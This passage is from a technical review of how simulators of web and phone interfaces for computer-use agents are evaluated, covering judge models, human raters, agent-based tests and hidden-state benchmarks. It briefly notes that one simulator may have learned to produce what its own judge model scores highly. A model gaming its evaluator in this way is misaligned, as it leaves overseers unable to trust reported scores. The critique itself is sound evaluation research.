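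On the bank transfer, adherence would favour a predicted success even more strongly than WebWorld's rubric does. The judge sees the user's intent, and a score of 8.0 to 9.4 requires, among other things, that the prediction clearly fulfils it. Scores from 1.0 to 2.9 are for actions that clearly failed, such as a click on a button after which the screen didn't move. If a bank's button does nothing because the account number is a digit short, a faithful prediction could score in that range. This too is an inference from the instructions, not a measured result.

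Identifiability can't distinguish a confirmation, a refusal and a duplicate payment, because all three follow a click and a judge that answers "click" is correct each time. The exception is a prediction that nothing changes, for which the judge would probably answer "wait" and the simulator would lose the point even if it was right. Comparison with the recorded screen is more promising, and the judge's general instructions tell it to penalise differences in content. But the detailed criteria for elements and layout concern presence, position, size and hierarchy, which can be the same whether a balance reads 700 or 200.

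A separate problem is that the judge for all four measures, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also the model that the researchers fine-tuned to make Code2World and the model that supplied the rewards during its reinforcement learning. One of those rewards used a prompt very similar to the one for adherence. Adherence was 78.5 after fine-tuning on recorded screens, 88.2 with that reward added, and 94.3 with a second reward for visual similarity as well. Some of the gain could come from Code2World learning to produce what this judge scores highly. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because two image-similarity scores that don't involve the judge also rose during the reinforcement learning. But those scores measure appearance and are weak evidence of whether the action had the right effect. Zheng and colleagues intend their judge to approximate human judgment, but they report no comparison with human ratings.

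### Asking people instead

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used human raters in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*. Their system, UI-Simulator, prompts GPT-4o-mini to generate pages for an agent to practise on. One version relies on what the model learned in training, while the other first retrieves a similar recorded page from the sites where the agent will later be tested.

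Three annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science each rated 40 trajectories drawn from both versions. They answered questions on eight dimensions, seven of which are scored as the percentage of satisfactory trajectories.

| Dimension | Web, with retrieval | Web, without | Android, with retrieval | Android, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic task | 91.4% | 94.2% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
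| Reasonable pages and transitions | 95.2% | 87.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Valid actions | 86.7% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Consistent reasoning by the agent | 86.7% | 73.3% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Task completed | 93.8% | 90.8% | 86.2% | 92.9% |
| Consistent trajectory | 97.1% | 91.7% | 93.9% | 95.9% |
| Meaningful task, not just a list of clicks | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Irrelevant steps (average number) | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.09 | 0.79 |

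Wang and colleagues write that the satisfaction rates consistently reach 90%, but 14 of the 28 are lower. The lowest, 73.3%, is for the agent's reasoning, not the simulated pages.

For 30 trajectories shared by the annotators, the paper reports pairwise agreement of 0.876, 0.890 and 0.976 without naming the statistic. If these are plain percentages of matching answers, they include agreement by chance. Two people who each answer "yes" at random 90% of the time will agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases.

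Most of the eight dimensions are about the quality of training data. Only the second is directly about the simulator's predictions, and the annotators had to judge it by what is typical for such an app, because an invented site has no recorded next page. Wang and colleagues give an example of an error that this way of judging can miss. An agent reading a post in a deep-learning forum clicks "Forums", which on the real site opens a list of all forums. The simulator instead produces a page of deep-learning discussions. Someone who knows the real site can see the mistake, but the page would look reasonable to most others.

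The task-completion rating even favors a simulator that accepts every submission, because a task such as sending a message passes if the message goes out in the final step. The raters were also checking tasks that a model had written after the agent finished, based on what the agent had done, so a high completion rate is less surprising. Wang and colleagues count it as a strength of simulation that the agent avoids real-site problems such as searches with no results. That is a fair argument when the goal is to produce many training examples, but a faithful simulator should be able to predict when a search will find nothing.

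### Whether judges agree with each other and with people

Xiao and colleagues tested whether their results depended on GPT-4o by having Claude Opus 4.1 judge seven of the simulators as well.

| Simulator | Factuality, GPT-4o as judge | Factuality, Opus 4.1 as judge | Turing, GPT-4o as judge | Turing, Opus 4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 72.8 | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.1 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
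| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 51.6 | 35.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.0 | 35.3 | 22.7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 27.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

The two judges rank the simulators in the same order on factuality. On the Turing score, only WebWorld-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places, by a fifth of a point. So the broad ranking doesn't depend on which of the two judges is used.

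Close comparisons are less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro leads WebWorld-8B on factuality by 0.2 points when GPT-4o is the judge and by 5.2 when Opus 4.1 is. The 0.3-point gap between WebWorld-32B and Opus 4.1 is therefore too small to mean much, and neither of those models was among the seven. There is also slight evidence of the bias that worried Chae and colleagues. GPT-4o's own predictions lose 7.9 points on factuality and 14.4 on the Turing score when another model judges them, the largest drop on each measure.

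Even perfect agreement on rankings wouldn't show that the judges are right about individual pages. Suppose a share $a$ of a simulator's predictions is correct, and a judge passes a share $p$ of the correct predictions and a share $q$ of the wrong ones. The simulator's score is then:

$$\text{score} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.30$, three simulators that are right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time would score 56%, 69% and 82%. These scores rank the simulators correctly, even though the judge accepts 30% of the wrong predictions. A second judge that makes similar mistakes will also agree with the first. If the accepted errors are mainly false confirmations, the score will be least reliable for submissions and payments. Finding out whether this is the case requires checking the judge's verdict on each transition against the right answer, including transitions where the site refused.

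*Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on judge models by comparing them with people. Its simulator, gWorld, also writes web code for the next phone screen. The main measure is the share of predictions judged consistent with the old screen and the action, averaged over three judges from different companies. As with Code2World's adherence measure, the judges don't receive the recorded next screen.

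For the human study, the researchers sampled 100 transitions and recruited 12 people. Three people judged each transition, giving 300 rankings in total. Each person saw the old screen, the action, the recorded next screen and four anonymous predictions, which they ranked from best to worst. The ten simulators' order by average human rank had a Spearman correlation of 0.806 with their order by judge score (1 would mean identical orders). Koh and colleagues conclude that the judges reliably reflect human preference, and cite earlier work on ViMo, another phone simulator, in support.

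That correlation is based on only ten averages, and it drops to 0.62 without the two gWorld models, which came first and second in both orders. Some of the differences between human rankings and judge scores are large. People ranked an image-editing model with a judge score of 13.4% above a language model with 50.0%. They also put Qwen3-VL-235B almost level with gWorld-8B, although its judge score was 51.5% against 74.9%. The second difference may have arisen because the raters mostly saw screens that rendered. Code that doesn't render fails automatically, and 29.5% of the Qwen model's code didn't render. Among its screens that did, the pass rate was about 73%, close to gWorld-8B's 76%.

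Ranking four predictions is a different task from deciding whether one is correct, because all four could be wrong. A rater might also prefer a tidy screen with the wrong result to an ugly one with the right result. The study supports using judges to compare simulators, but it doesn't measure how often a judge accepts a prediction that wrongly shows an action succeeding.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to answering that question, although Koh and colleagues ran it to check their training data. They had Gemini 3 Flash reproduce real next screens as web code, then compared these copies with screens the same model had predicted from the previous screen and the action. They sampled 100 screens and used two stronger models as judges. Gemini 3 Pro passed all the copies and 94.6% of the predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86.7% of the copies and 84.8% of the predictions.

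With Opus 4.5 as the judge, screens copied from what really happened did barely better than informed guesses, and in a sample of this size the difference could easily be chance. A judge without the recorded screen can only assess whether a result is plausible, so a good guess can pass even when it is wrong, though the guesses here may nearly all have been correct. Some of the copies that Opus 4.5 rejected probably contained copying errors, but others may have been accurate copies of screens that didn't look like the natural result of the action. For example, a judge without the recording could reject an insufficient-funds message on an account that shows 1,200, even if the bank displayed exactly that.

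## Judging a simulator by how well it serves an agent

Whether a program or a judge model compares the pages, someone has to decide which differences matter. Another way to decide is to count a difference only if it changes what an agent does. If a simulator invents the wrong headlines but an agent looking for the login button still finds it, the error hasn't affected the agent's task.

A short formula makes the idea exact for an agent that previews its actions. Let $u(a)$ be how good the real result of action $a$ would be for the user. The agent takes $\hat a$, the action whose predicted result scores highest with its value model, the language model that does the scoring. Errors in the prediction or the scoring then cost the user:

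$$\text{loss} = \max_a u(a) - u(\hat a)$$

The loss is zero whenever the best action ranks first, however inaccurate the predicted pages are, but one wrong figure can cause a large loss. In the earlier case, clicking "Send 500" again would send a second payment, and the agent could open the list of recent payments instead. If the simulator fails to predict the duplicate payment, it gets only the balance wrong, but the agent clicks and the user loses 500.

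This definition counts errors about payments much more heavily than errors about headlines, as a test of consequential actions should. The published tests, however, use cruder proxies for $u$, checking whether the agent picks the same next action or whether it completes a task.

### Comparing the agent's next choice

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, simulate Word, Excel and PowerPoint. One model describes in words what an action will change, and a second redraws the screenshot to match. To test the descriptions, the researchers use an Action Consistency Score, which works as follows:

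1. A frozen agent, meaning one that receives no further training, gets the user's instruction $T$, the real screenshot $I$, a correct description $D_{gt}$ of the screen, and accessibility data $A$ such as button labels. It chooses an action, $a_{gt} = \pi(I, D_{gt}, A, T)$.
2. The same agent gets the same instruction and accessibility data, but no screenshot, and the simulator's description $D_{wm}$ replaces the correct one. It chooses again, $a_{wm} = \pi(\varnothing, D_{wm}, A, T)$.
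3. A program compares the type of action (such as a click), the status (whether the agent considers the task finished), and the arguments (such as which button it clicks or what it types).

$$s = 0.25\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{type}} + 0.25\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{status}} + 0.50\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{arguments}}$$

Each indicator is 1 if the two choices match on that point and 0 otherwise. Screen positions may differ by up to 25 pixels, but button labels must be identical. If the agent fails to produce a valid action in either condition, $s$ is 0. The final score is the average over the test set.

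| Version of the simulator | GPT-4.1-mini as agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Fine-tuned on recorded transitions | 0.545 | 0.437 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 0.564 | 0.473 |

Both agents ranked the three versions in the same order. The score of 0.564 includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of cases in which the agent made the same choice. Two clicks with the same status score 0.5 even if one is on "Confirm" and the other on "Cancel". The average would be 0.564 if about 13% of the choices matched completely and all the others earned half marks.

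It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator, because the agent loses its screenshot in the second condition. Guan and colleagues do not report two controls that would help answer this. Giving the agent the correct description without the screenshot would show how high a perfect simulator could score, and giving it no description would show how well it does with the button labels alone.

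Applied to the bank transfer, the formula gives these scores for an agent that doesn't check the balance or the recipient:

| What the bank does | What the simulator predicts | Agent's choice on the real page | Agent's choice on the prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Anna Berg | Payment to Anton Berg | Click "Done", finished | Click "Done", finished | 1.0 |
| Pays twice, leaving 200 | One payment, leaving 700 | Click "Done", finished | Click "Done", finished | 1.0 |
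| Asks for confirmation | One payment, leaving 700 | Click "Confirm", not finished | Click "Done", finished | 0.25 |
| Rejects the account number | One payment, leaving 700 | Retype the number, not finished | Click "Done", finished | 0 |

The measure catches false confirmations well, since an agent that sees a refusal has more work to do. It misses the wrong recipient and the duplicate payment, because the agent has nothing left to do in either case. A more careful agent would notice both errors, so the same simulator could score lower with a better agent.

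The test data contain few chances to catch a false confirmation because Guan and colleagues sampled from successful sessions and removed steps where the screen didn't change.

The paper also tested whether previews improve an agent's choices. The agent proposes five actions, sees the predicted result of each, and picks one. The score is the share of 339 recorded steps on which the agent's choice matches the recorded action. The paper calls this a task completion rate, although nobody carries out the actions. With predicted screenshots, the score rose by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points for the four agents tested, or about 2 to 10 steps.

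The agents themselves limited the gains. Depending on the agent, the recorded action was missing from the five proposals on 34% to 47% of the steps, and on those steps no simulator could have helped. How the agent received the predictions also mattered. GPT-4.1-mini scored 43.6% without a simulator and 44.2% with the predicted screenshots, but 40.9% when it also received the simulator's descriptions from which the second model had drawn those screenshots.

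### Training and lookahead with WebWorld

A simulator used for training must instead be judged by whether agents that practise in it do better elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two agents on the 8,000 successful attempts generated with WebWorld, then measured the agents' success on WebArena and on MiniWob++, a collection of short tasks on small web pages.

| Agent | MiniWob++ before | MiniWob++ after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
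|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 59.3% | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9% | 63.2% | 15.1% | 24.3% |

The smaller agent gained 9.9 and 10.9 points, far more than the standard errors of 2 points or less, which shows that practice in WebWorld transfers to other sites. The comparison can't establish how faithful the simulator had to be, because it includes no agent trained on the same number of attempts from a worse simulator or from real sites. Some of the improvement may come just from studying thousands of successful attempts in the right format.

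WebWorld's optimistic bias is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Xiao and colleagues warn that the bias could hinder the learning of robust behaviour, but the agents still improved by about ten points. So a simulator can greatly improve task success while making the error that would matter most for payments.

When agents used WebWorld for lookahead on MiniWob++, the gains were much smaller. An agent without lookahead scored 64.3. When it chose among three candidates, with GPT-4o as the value model that compared the predicted pages, it scored 65.5 with WebWorld as the simulator and 64.5 with GPT-5. Xiao and colleagues count this as a win for WebWorld, but a one-point difference is well within the noise on this benchmark. Keeping WebWorld but using GPT-5 as the value model raised the score to 67.5. This gain is twice the difference between the two simulators, though neither difference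 is certain.

The researchers conclude that simulators are more useful for producing training data than for lookahead. They acknowledge that the results of these tests depend on the quality of the agent's other parts as well as the simulator's.

### The same simulators with different agents

A comparison on mobile phones shows how large that mixing can be. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators with different output formats on the same collection of phone sessions. One format describes only what changes, another describes the whole next screen, and a third is web code that a browser turns into an image. They also trained simulators that generate images directly, but these were slow and produced illegible text.

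They tested the first three formats on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks in which a program checks the device's state to decide whether the agent succeeded. Each agent proposed three actions, and Gemini 3 Flash chose among the predicted results. M3A and Mobile-Agent-v3.5 are frameworks that organise how an agent reasons and acts.

| Agent | No simulator | Description of changes | Description of whole screen | Rendered code |
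|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B in M3A | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in M3A | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash in M3A | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in M3A | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

The simulator that describes the whole screen raised one agent's success rate by 17 points and lowered another's by 5. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the success rate depends on the agent as well as the simulator and can't serve as a score for the simulator alone.

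Xu and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to how much the agents' proposals vary. On phone tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B is so confident that its three proposals are often nearly identical, leaving the simulator nothing to choose between. By their count, the simulator was used for about 45% of this agent's sampled actions, compared with 90% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

The study also contains the best evidence for testing simulators with agents. On Code2World's benchmark, the rendered-code simulator beat every rival on action adherence, identifiability, elements and layout. On AndroidWorld, it was the least useful format for four of the five agents. It did worst on tasks that involved entering or editing text, because its images could miss small changes and mislead the judge about progress. AndroidWorld's apps were also unfamiliar to the simulator, so the two results don't conflict, but the high scores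 on the first benchmark did little to predict the poor results on the second.

Some errors appear only when an agent has to choose between actions. When Gemini 3 Flash worked through recorded phone sessions with descriptions of changes, the judge tended to give high scores to waiting, and the share of steps with the right type of action fell from 77.2% to 64.2%. Each description of a screen after a short wait may have been accurate, so scoring one predicted page against one recorded page could miss the problem, which appeared only when the judge compared waiting with the alternatives. Such scoring might also pass every page from a simulator that predicted an equally plausible success for every button, even though those predictions would give the agent no reason to prefer one button over another.

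Agent-based tests can still disagree with one another. Rendered code was the best format for both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on the recorded sessions, but the worst of the three for both on AndroidWorld. Agents that practised in the simulators also got worse on AndroidControl, one of the recorded datasets, but better on AndroidWorld. Gemini's score with rendered code on the recordings looks too good. The model chose the right action on 71.63% of the steps, exactly the share on which at least one of its three proposals was right, so the judge would have had to pick the right proposal every time there was one.

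### What a perfect simulator would add

In the AndroidWorld comparison, the agent with a simulator also had two more proposals and a judge to choose among them. Without an agent that has the judge but no predictions, we cannot tell how much of Gemini 3 Flash's gain came from the simulator. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes that control and also tests what would happen if the predictions were perfect.

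Their agents work on 360 everyday desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 169 tasks in scientific software. At each step the agent proposes three actions and a judge picks one. To produce a perfect prediction, the researchers save the state of the virtual machine, carry out a proposed action, take a screenshot of the real result, and restore the saved state. The tutorials are task-specific instructions that people found and checked online or that a language model wrote after searching the web.

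The table shows success rates on the OSWorld tasks, with Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge and a limit of 50 steps per task. In the tutorial column, the agent and the judge both have the tutorial.

| What the judge knows about the future | No tutorial | With tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predicted descriptions, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Predicted descriptions, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
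| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

With tutorials, seeing the real future raised the success rate by at most 0.3 points in this table, and by 0.6 with a third step. The standard deviation over three runs was up to 3.6 points. Results were similar for the scientific software, where the same model scored 40.2% without a view of the future and between 39.1% and 42.4% with real screenshots. None of these gains was statistically significant.

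If a perfect simulator scores about the same as no simulator, task success can't rank the good simulators in between by fidelity. Even without tutorials, agents given real screenshots from two steps ahead had a success rate only 1.2 points higher than agents given a language model's predictions, so success rates alone hardly distinguish real outcomes from predicted ones.

The test is better at detecting harmful predictions. With tutorials, the predicted descriptions lowered success by 3 to 6 points, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute some of the problem to invented details. But the real futures were pictures and the predicted ones were text, so accuracy alone might not explain the difference.

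To find out why agents with perfect foresight still failed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. Most often, the agent wrongly concluded that it had completed the task and stopped too early. The next most common cause was that the judge failed to identify which of the real futures represented progress, and sometimes chose the same failed action again. A language model assigned these causes, so the exact ranking may be unreliable, but the finding that agents had the right information and didn't use it fits the scores.

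*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, similarly found that even a perfect simulator did not improve embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. There too, the main obstacle was how the agents used what they were shown. These findings concern particular agents and may not hold for later ones. Nguyen and colleagues used only Qwen models as agents and judges, and none had special training in reasoning about predicted futures. A better judge could make the same simulator look far more valuable.

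### What a completed task can hide

A success rate replaces $u$ with a pass or a fail. For a payment, whether the agent passes can have little to do with how much harm it did. Suppose the task is to send 500 to Anna Berg, and the program that checks the result looks for a payment of that amount to her:

| What the agent did | Result of the check | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Anna Berg once | Pass | 0 |
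| Paid Anna Berg twice | Pass | 500 |
| Stopped without paying | Fail | 0 |
| Paid Anton Berg instead | Fail | 500 |

A simulator gets the same credit whether it leads an agent to pay once or twice. If it makes the agent too cautious to pay, it scores zero, the same as if it had made the agent pay a stranger. A stricter check, such as requiring a final balance of 700, would catch the duplicate payment but still give both failures zero.

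A success rate doesn't show what kind of check produced it. AndroidWorld's checks inspect the state of the device, so they could detect a second payment or a deleted file if they were written to look for one. Finding out whether a task's check does this, in AndroidWorld or in WebArena, MiniWob++ or OSWorld, requires reading the checking program. None of the success tables that Xiao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues give for these benchmarks counts unwanted changes.

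## Testing whether the simulator keeps track of lasting and hidden state

Some lasting changes barely show on the next page. Suppose an agent deletes report.pdf from a phone's Downloads folder and then opens the search screen, which shows an empty box whether or not the file still exists. The agent types "report". If the simulator receives only the search screen and the typed text, it has no record of the deletion and may list the file again. A judge that checks one step at a time could pass every screen, because it is plausible both that a deleted file disappears from its folder and that a search finds a matching file.

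A transfer affects even more pages. After a payment of 500, the lower balance should also appear on the account overview and the next transfer form, and the list of transactions should include the payment. If the simulator gets the confirmation page right but still shows the old balance of 1,200 on the overview, an agent that practises there could learn that payments don't reduce the balance.

### Following a simulator through a whole session

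*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulators of phone apps on rollouts instead of single steps. It counts a rollout as contextually consistent if some plausible sequence of hidden phone states could explain every screen and allow every action. If a file disappears when the agent deletes it but then shows up in a search, the rollout would normally be inconsistent.

However, the simulator's hidden states may not match the real site's. If the real bank refuses a transfer but the simulator shows that it succeeded, then shows a balance of 700 on every later page, the rollout is wrong even though it is consistent.

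The benchmark has two parts. The first uses 500 recorded sessions of 5 to 20 steps from GUIOdyssey, a collection of phone sessions that span several apps. The simulator starts from the first real screen and receives the recorded actions one by one, while the later recorded screens are used only for scoring. In the second part, GPT-5.5 acts as an agent, using the predicted screens to attempt 200 tasks in 30 apps, including finance and shopping apps. Annotators first completed each task in an Android emulator to confirm that it was possible, and listed milestones that the agent should reach in order. Scoring the predictions does not involve the emulator.

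To measure persistence, GPT-5.5 also acts as a judge. It receives the task, the actions and the predicted screens, and answers five yes-or-no questions:

- Do the screens look like one continuous session?
- Does the object of the task, such as a particular song or contact, stay the same?
- Do saved items and changed settings remain in place?
- Does moving between apps preserve the context?
- Do late screens still depend on early ones?

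The score is the share of questions answered "yes". Progress on a recorded session is $L/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $L$ is the number of consecutive steps from the start that the predicted screens can support. With an agent, progress is the share of milestones it reaches in order.

| Simulator | Earlier steps in the input | Usability | Action adherence | Persistence | Progress | Milestones, with an agent |
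|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | No | 99.9 | 65.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 99.6 | 69.5 | 65.0 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 99.4 | 63.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 98.2 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 51.2 |
| Code2World | Yes | 96.0 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
| Code2World | No | 95.8 | 35.4 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 19.4 |
| Flux.2-dev | No | 94.1 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

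All columns except the last come from the recorded sessions. A model can generate convincing screens that don't reflect the action taken. Flux.2-dev, a general image generator, scores 94.1 on usability but only 16.4 on action adherence, and it makes no progress. The usability judge rates a single screen and is instructed to ignore whether it is the right one, so a clean picture of the wrong app can pass.

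The best progress on recorded sessions, 16.7, corresponds to two steps of a twelve-step session. This poor result is weak evidence about how well the simulator tracks lasting state, because a typical rollout fails before there is much to track. Fu and colleagues sorted 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 by main cause. About 42% came from missing knowledge of how apps work, such as what a save button does. Another 33% came from small early errors that grew as the simulator reused its own screens. The remaining 25% came from lost context, including forgotten text and missing saved items. These shares are approximate because the causes often overlap.

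Adding earlier steps to the input improved persistence. Code2World's score rose from 21.7 to 38.0, although its progress on recorded sessions hardly changed. Fu and colleagues conclude that gains in consistency do not bring proportional gains in progress. Milestone scores did improve in their tests with an agent, from 19.4 to 32.2 for Code2World and from 51.2 to 70.9 for GPT-5.5. But the added history covers at most three earlier screens and actions, so if an agent deletes a file and then takes four more steps, the simulator's input no longer includes the deletion.

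The score of 70.9 also warrants some caution because GPT-5.5 was the simulator, the agent and the judge. Like task-completion ratings, the milestones favour optimistic simulators. A simulator that shows an unsaved entry as saved may earn a milestone that a faithful simulator would miss.

Fu and colleagues inspected rollouts with high consistency scores and found that many contained errors, such as a wrong item, an outdated search query or a saved change that had disappeared. They warn that judges may penalise these errors too lightly when the layout looks reasonable. They don't say how often this happened, but the errors they list are the ones that matter most after a deletion or a payment.

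Running a rollout's actions in the real environment is one way to check it without relying on a judge's impression of the screens. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that in three structured text worlds, 91% to 96% of action sequences generated with a simulator also worked in the real environment. In WebShop, a practice shopping site, the figure was typically below 80%. The paper attributes this to the variety of search results, so the lower figure is weak evidence about whether the simulator kept track of purchases.

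### Two sessions that reach the same screen

A long rollout can fail for many reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the simulator has lost track of state. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) isolates this problem with a benchmark called StateAliasBench. "State aliasing" means that one visible screen can correspond to several hidden states, and the same action leads to a different result in each.

The benchmark consists of strict pairs. To make one, the researchers run two sessions, A and B, in real Android apps. In the deletion case, the agent in session A chooses to delete a file and confirms, while the agent in session B cancels. Both then go to the same empty search screen and type the file's name. Session A finds nothing and session B finds the file. Writing $O$ for the screen, $a$ for the next action, $Z$ for the hidden state and $Y$ for the relevant part of the result, a strict pair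 satisfies:

$$O^A = O^B, \qquad a^A = a^B, \qquad Z^A \neq Z^B, \qquad Y^A \neq Y^B$$

The 800 pairs come from 25 templates in four families, with 200 pairs in each family.

| Family | Templates | Hidden state | Shared action | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent Artifact | 9 | Where a file exists | Search for the file or open a folder | Whether the file appears |
| Clipboard | 5 | The copied text | Paste | The pasted text |
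| Ordered Collection | 5 | The order of a playlist or queue | Open the list | The complete order |
| Temporal Deadline | 6 | Whether a timer is running, and the time left | Wait, then open the notifications | No timer, a running timer or an alarm |

To confirm that the simulator receives the same input in both sessions, the researchers compared the entire request, including the processed screenshot and the description of the action. It was identical in all 800 pairs for both simulators tested, Code2World and gWorld. They also replayed one pair from each template three times. All 150 runs gave the expected result, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between A and B.

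A program, not a judge model, scores the predictions. It renders the predicted web code, reads the text that would be visible, and applies fixed rules. For example, typing a file's name into the search box doesn't count as finding the file, and a prediction is wrong if it shows pasted text from the other session. BranchExact is the share of individual predictions with the right result, and PairCorrect is the share of pairs in which both predictions are right.

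PairCorrect is the more useful of the two. A simulator that always lists the file, whether or not it was deleted, gets half of the deletion cases right but never gets both cases in a pair right.

The paper's appendix describes every template, which makes it possible to count the pairs that involve deleting or moving a file:

| What separates the two sessions | Templates | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only one deletes the file or a copy of it | 5 | 93 |
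| Only one moves the file | 2 | 53 |
| Only one copies the file | 2 | 54 |

Three of the five deletion templates first copy or move the file in both sessions, so the simulator has to combine two changes. Several others include a decoy, a second file that is deleted only when the target survives.

Deletions also occur outside the file family, but they don't distinguish the two sessions. In one timer template, both sessions delete a timer and start another, and in one playlist template, both empty the list and rebuild it. Some clipboard sessions overwrite previously copied text. No template involves replacing one saved file with another, making a payment, or sending a message.

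In the file family, the deletion is always in the past, and the simulator has to predict what a later search or opened folder will show. The benchmark therefore tests whether the simulator's predictions reflect an earlier deletion, not whether it can predict what a "Delete" button will do. A simulator might correctly predict that the button opens a confirmation box and still list the deleted file five screens later.

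### Why the screen alone is not enough

A screen-only simulator must make the same prediction for both sessions in a strict pair, and the cost of this is easy to calculate. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the true probabilities of the possible next screens after histories A and B. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of the two histories among sessions that reach the screen, and let $q$ be the simulator's single prediction. With the logarithmic penalty used earlier for refusals, the simulator's extra penalty compared with a perfect predictor that knows the history is:

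$$\pi_A D(P_A \,\|\, q) + \pi_B D(P_B \,\|\, q), \qquad D(P \,\|\, q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse it is to predict with $q$ when the true probabilities are $P$. Let $m = \pi_A P_A + \pi_B P_B$ be the weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. The extra penalty then splits into two parts:

$$\big[\pi_A D(P_A \,\|\, m) + \pi_B D(P_B \,\|\, m)\big] + D(m \,\|\, q)$$

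The last term is never negative and is zero when $q = m$, so the simulator does best by predicting the average. The part in square brackets, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, remains and is positive whenever the two histories lead to different probabilities.

Take the deleted file, and suppose half the sessions that reach the search screen deleted it and half left it in place. The best shared prediction gives "no matches" and "report.pdf" a probability of one half each. After a deletion, the true result is certain to be "no matches", so

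$$D(P_A \,\|\, m) = 1 \cdot \ln \frac{1}{1/2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

and the same holds for the other history. The average is therefore also 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A larger model or more training data cannot bring this down, because the missing fact is not in the input.

The 0.69 depends on the two histories being equally common. The researchers built the strict pairs to have that balance, but ordinary use doesn't guarantee it. If only one in a hundred sessions at the search screen had deleted the file, the average log loss from not knowing the history would be about 0.06 nats. In the sessions with a deletion, though, the best shared prediction would give the true result a probability of only 1%, for a log loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. So StateAliasBench can show that a screen-only design loses information, but it doesn't measure how often that would matter to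 real users.

The argument also explains why both simulators scored 0% on PairCorrect in all four families when given only the screen and the action. Under the published settings, a simulator always gives its most likely answer, so two identical requests produce the same page, which cannot be right for both sessions. Because of this test design, even a much better screen-only model would score 0%.

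### Adding the history or the hidden state

The more informative results come from giving the simulators extra information. In the table, each cell shows PairCorrect for Code2World and then for gWorld.

| Extra information | Files | Clipboard | Lists | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| The full history | 2% / 14% | 51% / 46% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% |
| A state recovered from the history | 80% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 71.5% / 68% | 81% / 86.5% |
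| The true state | 85% / 93% | 100% / 98% | 84% / 84.5% | 95% / 100% |

The full history contains the information the simulator needs in these pairs, but providing it helped much only with the clipboard. With the history, gWorld got 45.75% of individual file predictions right but only 14% of pairs. Guessing at random whether the file existed would give 50% and 25%. The comparison isn't exact, because the scoring rules also reject some badly drawn screens, but there is little sign that gWorld used the history to predict whether the file existed. Its developers designed it to predict from a single screen, and a simulator trained on histories might do much better.

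To recover the state, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 2,538 sessions with known hidden states. The model reads the history and writes a short record of the state, such as whether a file exists in its old and new locations. The record was exactly right in 88.6% of sessions, so most of the information that the simulators failed to use could be recovered from the history.

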